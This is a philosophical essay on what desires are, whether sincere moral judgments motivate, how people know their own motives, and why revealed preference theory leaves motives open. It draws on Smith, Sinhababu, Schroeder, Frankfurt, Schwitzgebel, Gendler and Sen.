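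Action also seems unsuited to fulfilling some desires. Someone may want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Action theorists often reply that these are wishes, not desires. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the theory doesn't cover some of what people sincerely say they want.

Proctor adds the case of a married man who finds the idea of an affair with a particular woman attractive, though nothing could induce him to have one. We can't analyse his desire by listing what he would do to satisfy it, because he would do nothing. But the desire could still be a disposition. A glass in bubble wrap is fragile even though it won't break when someone drops it, and the man's self-control may similarly prevent his desire from producing its usual effects. His friends might still find some evidence of the desire in his efforts not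 to act on it, such as avoiding places where he would meet the woman.

### Pleasure as the mark of desire

Galen Strawson connects desire primarily with pleasure. In a refined version of his proposal, to desire *p* is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe that *p*, or displeased when you believe that *p* is false. This theory is also dispositional, so it can answer the objection that people have desires they aren't currently feeling. Someone can be disposed to feel something without feeling it now. Smith's opponents can therefore appeal to both feelings and dispositions, and much of the remaining argument is about which dispositions matter.

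In his best argument, Strawson imagines beings who have never been able to move or try to do anything, but who feel pleased by some events and upset by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such beings would seem to desire the things that would please them, and that some people with neurological injuries might be real examples. If such beings do have desires, then desire doesn't require a disposition to act.

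We can also imagine the opposite case of beings who pursue food, build shelters and avoid danger without feeling any pleasure or displeasure. Our intuitions about this case are less clear. Something in these beings sets goals and produces action toward them, which would make it a motive, but action-based and pleasure-based theories disagree about whether it is also a desire.

The main difficulty for the pleasure-based theory is that pleasure looks like an effect of desire. We usually say that Nora was pleased to get her tea because she wanted it, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. Strawson can answer that the desire is the standing disposition and the pleasure is an episode it produces, but some philosophers will still think that something else underlies both.

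Smithies raises a further problem, using the examples of two women who want to watch an unusual sport. Barbara is depressed without knowing it. She feels nothing as she watches, but she asks the bartender not to change the channel. Smithies thinks she still has a disposition to feel pleasure, but her depression blocks it. Charlotte's case is harder. She wants to see the sport again only because she doesn't know whether she ever will, and she would lose interest as soon as she formed a belief either way. So although she has the desire now, no belief about whether it will be fulfilled would please or displease her.

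Smithies therefore revises the theory to say that desiring something is being disposed to feel pleasure *in what you imagine* when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. Charlotte can imagine watching the game while she remains uncertain, so her desire is no longer a counterexample. The pleasure has to be directed at what you imagine. If a quirk of someone's nerves gave him a pleasant tingle in the toes when he pictured rain, that wouldn't mean he wanted rain.

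If Smithies is right, people have an unusually good way of finding out what they want. Katherine, who imagined holding a newborn and felt happy, was observing her desire at work. But people also enjoy imagining things they have no intention of doing. Someone might love to picture herself resigning in the middle of a meeting, yet keep her job every time she has the chance to resign. Smithies would probably have to say that she wants to resign but wants other things more. An action theorist could say much the same, provided she would resign if nothing else were at stake. If she wouldn't resign even then, the two disagree about whether she wants to.

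### Attention and learning

T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in "directed attention". Someone has such a desire when the thought of *p* keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of *p*. This account is appealing because it matches what it is like to be unable to stop wanting something. While she is reading, the student may keep thinking of the party as something good that she is missing.

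Scanlon's account describes only desires that are active at the moment, and he offers it as sufficient for having a desire, not as a complete theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to long-term desires by adding a disposition to notice reasons for wanting something. It also suggests a difficulty through the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. Her desire draws her attention to news of the game, people talking about it, and reasons for wanting the team to win. It isn't obvious why only one of these effects should be essential to the desire.

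Timothy Schroeder argues that we should look for whatever in the brain produces all the familiar signs of desire. He identifies it as the reward system, which releases dopamine. Carolyn Morillo had already proposed that activity in this system causes action, but she took that activity to be pleasure itself, whereas Schroeder thinks it is only a cause of pleasure. Some drugs that cause pleasure work independently of the system, and rats deprived of it can still enjoy tastes. He says the system's activity is an unconscious form of learning in which outcomes that count as rewards change what the animal later tends to do. So on his view, to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive this kind of learning.

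Schroeder's theory explains why the signs of a desire can vary while the desire stays the same. A parent may do less for her child in the evening, when she is tired and low, than when she is alert and cheerful, but it would be odd to conclude that she cares less about the child's welfare every evening. If the desire is a learning mechanism and action is only one of its effects, her actions can vary without any change in the desire. A theory that defines a desire's strength by a single effect has more trouble with such cases, because every fluctuation in that effect would seem to be a change in the desire.

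The theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it could never act to bring them about and felt nothing when the sun came out, provided that it represented sunny days and learned from them in the right way. Critics find this hard to believe, because our ordinary idea of desire is mostly about acting and feeling. Schroeder can reply that scientists often discover that a thing's nature differs from the signs by which people recognise it. His case then depends on whether "desire" names one natural mechanism.

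### Several effects at once

On holistic theories, to have a desire is to have enough of its usual features, with no single one defining it. These features include acting for the end, taking pleasure in it, noticing reasons for it and thinking it good. The radio man can then count as a borderline case, which seems right, but few of these theories include a minimum number of features.

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, argues that an agent with an active desire is motivated to do what she believes would help fulfil it. Her motivation increases with the strength of the desire and with how likely she thinks the action is to work. The desire also directs her attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie rather than the grain of the table.

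The same desire causes pleasure when its fulfilment comes to seem more likely, and displeasure when it comes to seem less likely. Sinhababu says the pleasure is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire and to the change in probability. We can write this as:

pleasure ≈ *k* × strength of desire × change in probability

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the person. If the student's estimate of her chance of passing rises from 50% to 90%, she should be about twice as pleased as if it had risen to 70%. If a rise of 20 percentage points in her chance of passing pleases her more than an equal rise in her chance of getting to the party, that is evidence that she wants to pass more than she wants to get to the party. Nobody could measure her pleasure precisely, but the formula makes the theory more testable.

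Sinhababu also divides desires into positive desires and aversions. A positive desire, such as wanting a delicious meal, brings delight or disappointment. An aversion, such as not wanting to miss a flight, brings relief or anxiety. People sometimes use "desire" only for the positive kind, so the student could truthfully say that she had no desire to revise, even though an aversion to failing kept her at her desk. Her friends could check this by asking whether she feels anxious when she pictures herself failing and relieved when she finds she knows an answer.

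Vivid thoughts make a desire more "violent", in Hume's sense. Sinhababu suggests that Hume's Athenians might have voted differently if they could have pictured burning enemy ships and raiding coastal kingdoms. He thinks a vivid image greatly intensifies a person's feelings and increases her motivation by less. So if the donor sees a photograph of a famine, her distress will probably make the increase in her motivation to give seem larger than it is.

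This account helps with the problem Qu raised, that "only desires set ends" is trivial if a desire is just whatever sets ends. Sinhababu's desires also have to affect feeling and attention, and he accepts that his theory would be in trouble if people didn't have the feelings it predicts. If the student revised but felt no anxiety about failing and no relief when things went well, and her thoughts were never drawn to the test, that would be evidence against saying that a desire moved her. A rationalist might still claim that judging that she ought to revise can produce the same feelings. If so, finding those feelings wouldn't settle the dispute.

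*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) treats desire's links to action and pleasure as necessary, and its links to attention and vivid images as contingent. Barbara is a problem for this version because she asks to keep watching the game but feels nothing. Sinhababu would have to say either that she has no desire or that depression can block even a necessary effect. A being that never had feelings couldn't have desires in this sense. His 2009 paper defends the theory only for human beings and allows that other possible agents might be moved to act differently.

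### What each theory makes of the evidence

The table shows what each theory implies for someone who wants to know what an agent desires. The entries on evidence and avowals are inferences from the definitions, and philosophers who hold the theories might dispute some of them.

| Theory | What a desire consists in | Best evidence of one | Weight of an avowal | Could a being without feelings have one? |
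|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt state (Smith's target) | A feeling | What the agent feels | High, if she is sincere and identifies the feeling correctly | No |
| Action-based | A disposition to do what she believes will bring about the end | What she does as her options and beliefs change | Moderate, since she may predict herself well or badly | Yes |
| Pleasure-based | A disposition to feel pleasure at the end, or at imagining it | Her feelings when she imagines or gets it | High for how she feels, lower for what pleases her about it | No |
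| Attention-based | A tendency to keep noticing apparent reasons for the end | What keeps coming to mind and what she notices | Moderate, since she may not notice where her attention goes | Perhaps, if things can appear in a favourable light without feeling |
| Learning-based | Use of representations of the end to drive reward-based learning | Which outcomes change her later behaviour, and evidence from her brain | Low, since the learning is unconscious | Yes |
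| Holistic | Enough of the usual features of desire | A pattern across action, feeling, thought and attention | Moderate, as one sign among several | Yes, if it has enough of the other features |
| Sinhababu's | A state that drives action and pleasure, and in people also attention | Whether action, feeling and attention point to the same end | Moderate, since she may not count an aversion as a desire | No |

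On most of these theories, a desire's effects are better evidence of it than the agent's statement of what she wants. But the theories differ on which effects matter, and several include pleasure, anxiety or attention, which other people can't observe directly. Anyone who looks only at behaviour therefore relies on something close to the action-based theory, and may miss the difference between the radio man and a music lover.

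An observer will often have to ask about the inner effects. The student's statement that she revised because she knew she should is weak evidence, since it includes a theory about what moved her. If she says that her stomach turned over whenever she pictured the results list, she is reporting something she is much better placed to know. On the pleasure-based theory and Sinhababu's, this is direct evidence that she wanted not to fail.

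## What a sincere moral view says about motivation

A student who says she knew she should revise is expressing a view about what she ought to do, and so is a donor who says that giving is right. Many philosophers believe that nobody can sincerely hold such a view without being moved by it to some extent. If they are right, the donor's friends can learn something about her motives from her moral opinions alone, provided she means what she says.

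### The internalist's claim

In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich imagines a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to. He says he is going home to bed, now that the problem is off his mind. You ask whether he means to vote first, and he answers that he knows he ought to but doesn't see why that gives him any motive. Most of us would be baffled and wonder whether we had really convinced him.

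Motivational internalists explain this reaction by saying that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, state the strong version, which they call simple internalism:

Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it.

A "judgment" here is a state of mind, not a remark, so someone who lies about their moral views is not a counterexample. Simple internalism also requires only that the judgment motivate "at least somewhat", so it can still be true if the friend feels slightly motivated to vote but goes to bed anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers have given up the stronger idea, which J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that knowing what is good overrides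 every other motive.

Michael Smith defends a weaker version in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, explains, Smith accepts that weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion can all stop a moral judgment from motivating someone. He therefore says that a person who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Let *J* stand for making the judgment, *M* for having some motivation to act on it and *I* for being practically irrational. With □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", the positions are:

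Simple internalism: □(J → M)

Smith's internalism: □(J → (M ∨ I))

Externalism: ◇(J ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬I)

The externalist thinks that someone could make a moral judgment, be entirely rational and not be moved at all.

Smith expects moral judgment and motivation to be connected because of what he thinks moral judgments are about. Roughly, to judge that giving is right is to believe that one would want to give if one were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones and a coherent set of desires. Smith calls someone irrational if she believes this about herself and still has no desire to give, because her attitudes don't fit together. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) no longer accepted his original argument that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires, but he still thought that moral judgments and motivation are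 necessarily connected in some way.

Other internalists go further and say that a moral judgment is itself something like a desire. They start from simple internalism, add Hume's claim that beliefs can't motivate anyone by themselves, and conclude that moral judgments aren't beliefs. On this view, when the donor sincerely says that giving is right, she is expressing a motive to give. No other theory makes a sincere moral statement such direct evidence of motivation. But the argument depends on simple internalism. If Smith is right that irrational people can judge an act right without being motivated to do it, moral judgments could still be beliefs.

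### The amoralist

Externalists appeal to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments and is completely unmoved by them. Bromwich mentions a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt an overweight classmate, and two colleagues who eagerly begin an affair they believe is wrong. But these people may not be completely unmoved. The bully, for example, may feel a reluctance that his enjoyment easily outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger example of a woman who judges that she ought to work for the sick and poor, and does so for twenty years. Then she decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue. She still thinks she ought to, and she isn't depressed or confused.

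Internalists usually reply that amoralists don't really make moral judgments. R. M. Hare thought they use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong. This is plausible for a criminal who tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence, but it is hard to believe about the aid worker, who used the word sincerely for twenty years and still thinks the same things are wrong.

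Bromwich argues that a person can apply a word to the right things without understanding it. She borrows Tyler Burge's case of a man, whom she names Albert, who identifies sofas as reliably as anyone else but comes to believe that they are works of art or religious artefacts, and that most would collapse if someone sat on them. Albert doesn't understand what a sofa is. Bromwich can fairly conclude that calling the right actions "wrong" doesn't prove that an amoralist understands the word. But Albert holds a strange theory and would tell us about it, whereas the aid worker says only ordinary things about morality. Albert's case gives us no reason to think that motivation is the missing part of her understanding.

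*The Externalist and the Amoralist* asks how someone who believes a thing is good, but doesn't care about it at all, differs from someone who doesn't believe it. An example from Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, suggests an answer, although she uses it to argue that all beliefs can motivate. Margot supposedly believes that flatbacks are an endangered species of marine turtle. Yet she shakes her head when a colleague asks if she knew this, and later says she hadn't realised that any marine turtles were dying out. It is hard to see in what sense she believes this. The aid worker, by contrast, would tell a young doctor that he ought to help, object if somebody denied it, and infer that she herself is now falling short. Someone without the moral belief would do none of these things.

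There is a little evidence about how people connect moral understanding with motivation. Björklund and colleagues report that when Shaun Nichols asked non-philosophers about psychopaths, most said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. They also describe Adina Roskies's argument from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. These patients pass tests of moral thinking but apparently aren't moved by moral considerations. Critics doubt both that the patients have moral beliefs and that they lack moral motivation.

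Philosophers may have different concepts of moral judgment, which would explain why neither side can persuade the other with examples. Smith now accepts that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined.

Some internalists have responded by loosening the connection between moral judgment and motivation. Björklund and colleagues compare two women who say that a life of service is good. One used to live by this, while the other has never cared about anyone else. Many people would accept that the first woman still holds the moral view and doubt that the second ever did. "Deferred" internalists therefore require only that a moral judgment either come with motivation or be suitably connected to other moral judgments that do, such as the person's own earlier ones. If they are right, the aid worker's twenty years of service are good evidence that she means what she says now,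 but her saying it is no longer evidence that she still has any motivation to go back.

### The listless believer

Depression raises a related difficulty. Bromwich describes a mother with postnatal depression who firmly believes it is wrong to neglect her baby but can't bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Older writers called a similar condition "accidie". In *Evaluation without Motivation?*, Tenenbaum (2009) describes a sufferer as someone who supposedly still accepts that various things are valuable but isn't motivated to pursue any of them.

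If a depressed mother has no motivation at all to feed her baby, simple internalism implies that she no longer judges neglect to be wrong. Smith can say that she still makes this judgment but that depression has made her practically irrational. Bromwich objects that Smith merely assumes that depression removes people's motivation without changing their moral views. She cites clinical studies in which depressed people have irrational thoughts and unjustifiably negative views of themselves, their surroundings and their future.

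She is right that Smith needs an argument here. But the studies don't show that depressed people lose their moral beliefs, and a mother who thinks too badly of herself may be even more convinced that neglect is wrong. If she lies awake hating herself for a missed feed, that is good evidence that she still believes this. It may also be evidence that she still has some motivation, in which case she isn't a counterexample to simple internalism.

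Roskies has a different objection to Smith's exception, which is that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, it is trivial that practically rational people want to do what they judge right. Smith's account of practical rationality in terms of coherent attitudes is meant to avoid this problem. Even so, anyone who uses his principle to interpret other people needs evidence of irrationality besides the missing motivation. Otherwise, they could use the exception to explain away every case in which someone lacks the motivation to do what they judge right.

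### Whether good people want to do right as such

Smith's main argument against externalism concerns people who change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes protests outside a clinic. A friend then persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is good and strong-willed. An internalist can say that her motivation changed because her judgment did. Smith thinks an externalist can explain the change only by supposing that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right.

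Philosophers call a desire to do what is right *de dicto* when the idea of rightness is part of what the person wants. The desire is *de re* when she wants some particular thing that she believes is right, such as telling a friend the truth, and the idea of rightness needn't be part of what she wants. Smith says that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children, and that caring only about doing right as such is "a fetish or moral vice". He imagines a man who wants to save his wife rather than a stranger, but only because he believes it is right and he wants to do what is right.

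Strandberg (2007) replies in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* that most changes of mind can be explained without such a desire. Suppose a woman refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. She learns that they won't, decides that she ought to give, and starts giving. She wanted to help people in need all along, and has now discovered that giving would help them. Even a person who changes her view of what makes actions right may already have a desire that suits the new view. Someone who abandons egoism, for instance, usually had a few unselfish impulses before. The externalist has to say that she wanted to do right as such only if she had no desire that suited her new view.

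Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, argues that wanting to do what is right because it is right can be admirable. In one of his examples, a woman who is tired of her husband and momentarily indifferent to his feelings meets someone charming at a party, but goes home alone because she wants to do the right thing. In another, a father learns that his son is a murderer and reports him, knowing that he will be executed. It would be grotesque to demand that a good father want this for its own sake. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that concern for someone may begin with the desire to be moral and later continue without it.

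I think these replies defeat Smith's argument as a refutation of externalism.

 

His distinction still helps interpret the donor. "I give because it is right" could mean that she wants to do right as such, or that she wants hungry people to eat and thinks giving is right because it feeds them. Her friends could ask whether she would keep giving if she became convinced that she had already given as much as morality requires. She could stop if she only wanted to do right, but she would still have a reason to give if she wanted hungry people to eat.

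The donor may not be able to say which desire moves her. Smith and Philip Pettit distinguish the considerations in the foreground, which a person attends to, from the background desires that make those considerations move her. Strandberg points out that a desire to do right as such could also be in the background. So the donor might think only about the harvest and the hungry, and report this accurately, while a general wish to be moral keeps her giving.

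### What follows from the judgment

Suppose a hundred people say they ought to give to famine relief, and ninety of them have some motivation to give. A simple internalist must say that the other ten don't really judge that they ought to. Smith can say that some of the ten do make this judgment but are practically irrational, and an externalist can say that all ten make it and are perfectly rational. But if we pick one of the hundred at random and know only what she said, all three should put the probability that she has some motivation at 90%. Accepting internalism doesn't make her words a better guide to her motives, because the internalist replaces doubt about whether her judgment motivates her with doubt about whether she has made the judgment.

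The theories do differ if we already know that she makes the judgment. If simple internalism is true, she must have some motivation to act on it. On Smith's version, we should presume that she has some unless we find that she is depressed or addicted. Externalism doesn't guarantee any, but an externalist can still think that moral judgment and motivation are very reliably connected in human beings. David Brink suggests that if sympathy is a deep and common part of human psychology, as Hume believed, moral motivation could be widespread and predictable without being necessary. An externalist who accepts this might be as confident about the donor as Smith is, but that confidence would depend on facts about human beings, so we couldn't simply extend it to a creature with a different psychology.

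One recent form of internalism offers even less help to an observer. Jon Tresan compares moral beliefs to planets. We call an object a planet only if it orbits a star, but being a planet isn't what keeps it in orbit. Similarly, we may call a belief "moral" only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief doesn't produce the motivation. The donor's friends would therefore have to find out whether she is motivated, or on Tresan's own version whether her community is, before they could say that her belief was a moral one.

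Internalism also leaves open why the donor pays. Andrew Sneddon describes people who do what they judge to be right solely for non-moral reasons, and he thinks their moral judgments can be genuine. The donor could sincerely judge that giving is right and therefore feel some pull toward giving, yet make every payment because her colleagues would notice if she stopped. Her moral view would then come with a motive, as internalists claim, but a different motive would make her pay.

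### How a speaker knows her own mind

A statement about oneself is sincere if the speaker believes it, but it can still be false. Russ Shafer-Landau imagines a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, can't get interested in the work, and drops out after a summer job shows her that she loves carpentry. She was sincere when she said she wanted to be a lawyer, but she may have been wrong. How often we should expect such mistakes depends on how people know what they want.

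Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), argues that people normally answer questions about their own attitudes by thinking about what the attitudes concern. If you ask someone whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather, not herself. If you ask the future law student whether she wants to be a lawyer, she considers what is good and bad about being one and makes up her mind. Her answer has authority because the question is hers to settle. Moran doesn't extend this to hunger and other cravings that don't depend on reasons. He also recognises that this way of answering can fail. A woman in therapy may accept, on good evidence, that she is angry with her dead parent for abandoning her, even though she can find no convincing reason to be angry.

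Moran's account suits moral views well. The donor can find out whether she thinks giving is right by considering whether it is right, and she is unlikely to be mistaken about her conclusion. But she can infer what she wants from that conclusion only if her desires follow her judgment, and internalists and externalists disagree about that connection. The law student may have reasoned carefully, concluded that the law was worth wanting, and failed to want it. The donor also can't settle by deliberation what caused her nine years of payments.

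Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), thinks that avowals get their authority by directly expressing the speaker's mental state. Unlike a wince, an avowal can also be true or false, so her account allows for mistakes, as when a nervous patient cries that it hurts before the dentist's drill has touched him. If the donor sees a photograph of a famine and blurts out that somebody has to feed those children, she may well be expressing her concern directly in Bar-On's sense.

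Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), held that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, by paying attention to what they do and say. They usually know themselves better because they have more evidence. Ryle thought unguarded talk was especially revealing, since a person who isn't choosing her words isn't trying to give an impression. Peter Carruthers developed a modern version of this view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He accepts that people are directly aware of their feelings, mental images and inner speech, but argues that to know what they want or have decided, they must interpret these with the same ability they use to interpret other people. They do this so quickly that they don't notice it, and the results seem like direct knowledge.

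On Carruthers's view, the law student may have found the words "I want to be a lawyer" running through her head and taken them at face value. Her real motive for going to law school could have been the prestige, or a wish to please her parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests both explanations on behalf of Hume's followers, and adds that people's reports about themselves are "notoriously unreliable". Experiments are needed to find out how unreliable they are.

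Ryle and Carruthers give the most plausible account of how the donor could know that she gives because it is right. She can see the evidence better than her friends can, including feelings she has never mentioned, but she also has more reason than they do to prefer a flattering answer.

### Professing one thing and doing another

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck becomes tormented by guilt because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men looking for runaways stop him and ask about the man on his raft, and Huck tells them the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do what he believes is right.

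Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks Huck deserves more credit. Huck has spent a long time with Jim and has come to see him as a person much like himself. In her view, Huck is moved by what makes it right to help Jim, even though he would deny that it is right. In terms of Smith's distinction, Huck sets off in the canoe out of a desire to do right as such, but then acts on a direct concern for something that really is right.

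Huck sincerely believes he ought to turn Jim in. The belief moves him to set out and makes him feel guilty when he fails, so he isn't a counterexample to internalism. But anyone who relied on this belief to predict his actions and judge his character would get both wrong. His own explanation, that he was weak, is no better. Lillehammer objects that Smith's principle makes it irrational not to be motivated by one's moral judgment, however poor the judgment. If Huck had felt no inclination to hand Jim over, Smith would have to count that against his rationality.

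Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet a clever remark in class surprises her more from a black student than from a white one, and it takes more to convince her that a black student is bright. Schwitzgebel thinks that a belief is a whole pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. Juliet has only part of the pattern for believing in equal intelligence, so he says that she is in between believing it and not believing it. Her judgment that the races are equally intelligent is sincere, but a momentary judgment isn't enough to give her the standing belief.

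Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet does believe that the races are equal, and that her surprise in class comes from an "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with her belief. *Alief and Belief* (2008) considers visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they still tremble. Their alief combines an impression of the drop, a feeling of fear and an urge to get off. It comes from habit and association, so evidence that the glass is strong does little to change it.

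If Gendler is right, Juliet believes what she says, while for Schwitzgebel she believes it at best partly. Her reactions in one classroom may not show who is right, since both expect her surprise. Her slower decisions would be more informative. If she had a week to choose a research assistant, thought hard about it and still underrated the black candidates, a quick, automatic response would be a less plausible explanation. It would be more plausible that she doesn't fully believe what she says.

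### The unwilling addict

The unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) knows what is moving him. He wants the drug, but he also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. A second-order volition is more than a wish to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might wish to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

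When the unwilling addict takes the drug, his effective motive is his craving, which is stronger than the motive he endorses. If he says "I want to stop", he is reporting the endorsed motive correctly. He would be wrong only if he meant that the wish to stop governs what he does. Smith counts addiction as a form of practical irrationality, so his principle wouldn't guarantee that this man has any motivation to stop, though the man does have some.

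Gary Watson asked in 1975 why an addict's second-order desire, which is only another desire, should represent his own standpoint any more than his craving does. Watson proposed that a person's standpoint consists of what she values on calm reflection. If he is right, a sincere moral statement is unusually good evidence of a motive the person endorses, because it directly reports those values.

Frankfurt contrasts this man with a "wanton" addict, who also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Both might take the same drug equally often, so a record of their doses wouldn't distinguish them. The unwilling addict's friends could check whether he pays for treatment, asks them to hold his money, or is relieved when his supplier leaves town. If he does these things, they should believe him when he says he wants to stop. To predict whether he will take the drug tonight, they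 would do better to look at how often he has resisted it before.

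## Why behaviour alone leaves motives open

The economic theory of revealed preference starts from a record of a person's choices and leaves out her reasons for them. Economists can use it to help predict what people will buy, but not to tell whether a donor pities the hungry or wants to impress her colleagues.

### A ranking from choices

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory in 1938, and economists now call it revealed preference theory. His central rule is that if a person chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, she never chooses *y* when she could have had *x*. With C(S) for the option she chooses from a set S, and *x* and *y* for two different options:

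If C(S) = x and y is in S, then C(T) ≠ y for every set T that contains x.

Suppose the donor has £30 to spare and sends it to the charity when she could have bought shoes. She has revealed a preference for giving over buying the shoes. If next month she can give, buy the shoes or go to a concert, the rule allows her to give or go to the concert, but not to buy the shoes.

The rule allows some inconsistencies. If she chooses between two options at a time, she can choose giving over shoes, shoes over the concert and the concert over giving without breaking it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how later economists completed the theory. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added restrictions that exclude such circles. If a person's choices satisfy these restrictions, we can represent the choices by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers.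 In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite list of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict what people will choose in new situations.

For the donor, the numbers might be 3 for giving, 2 for the shoes and 1 for the concert. 300, 20 and 1 would work equally well, because only the order matters. Giving comes first whether she pities the hungry, thinks she owes them help or wants her colleagues to admire her.

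Samuelson left motives out on purpose. According to Beck, he wanted to remove utility from economics because economists widely believed that nobody could measure it. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes the common view that the young Samuelson was a committed behaviourist, and says that from about mid-1938 Samuelson supported a theory of choice based on ordinal utility, in which only the order of the utility numbers matters.

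Some economists and philosophers go further than Samuelson's rule and claim that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Beck rejects this, partly because preferences could then no longer explain choices. "She gave because she prefers giving" would mean little more than that she gave because she gives. Defenders can answer that "preference" is a technical term in economics. Beck points out that an economist who uses it that way at work can still be describing her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. But then a preference in the technical sense isn't a motive, and an economist who has found a donor's preference still has to ask what the donor's motive is.

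### Sen's objections

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1993) argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as her objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She has broken Samuelson's rule, because she first chose nothing over an apple and then chose that apple when she could still have had nothing. Yet she is consistently following a policy of never taking the last one. In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

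An economist can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. Beck reports a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices are consistent if we distinguish tea before a meeting from tea on an ordinary day. But we need some idea of what she cares about to know which details to include. If we include every detail, she never faces the same option twice, and none of her choices could be inconsistent.

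Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that even consistent choices can mislead an observer. Two prisoners must decide whether to confess. If both confess, they each get ten years, and if neither does, they each get two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twenty. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. If they stay silent because they follow a code against informing, they act like people who care about each other's sentences, although each may care only about his own. An observer who inferred their preferences from their silence would probably get them wrong.

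In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complains that economists expect a single ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare, actual choices and view of what she should do. Someone who had no use for these distinctions, he says, "must be a bit of a fool". He argues that concern for others can affect a choice through sympathy or commitment. Sympathy makes another person's welfare part of your own, as when hearing about torture makes you sick. You act from commitment if hearing about torture leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose something that is worse for them than an available alternative.

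Two donors can make the same payments from different motives. One can't enjoy her dinner while others starve, and gives from sympathy. The other would enjoy hers just as much either way, and may give from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's paper, one that is a feeling and another that motivates action. A donor might therefore be upset by a report of famine but give for another reason.

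Sen illustrates the distinction with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when he says the small one, replies that he has nothing to complain about. Sen thinks the first boy's anger suggests that he would have acted from commitment, because he would have been content if he had wanted his friend to enjoy the large apple. Peacock, in a book on Sen, says that the example leaves much unclear. The boy might have been looking forward to being thanked. Still, his reaction is evidence of his motive that his choice alone would not have provided. He also never made that choice, and the second boy learned what it would have been by asking him.

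### Choices depend on beliefs

Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists need preferences to be subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs. Economists may think they have defined preferences by choices, he says, but they don't use the concept that way. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) traces the mistake to a reasonable desire for testable theories, which led some economists to conclude wrongly that they must never mention states they can't observe. That position is especially hard to defend in game theory, because what a player does depends on what she expects the other players to do.

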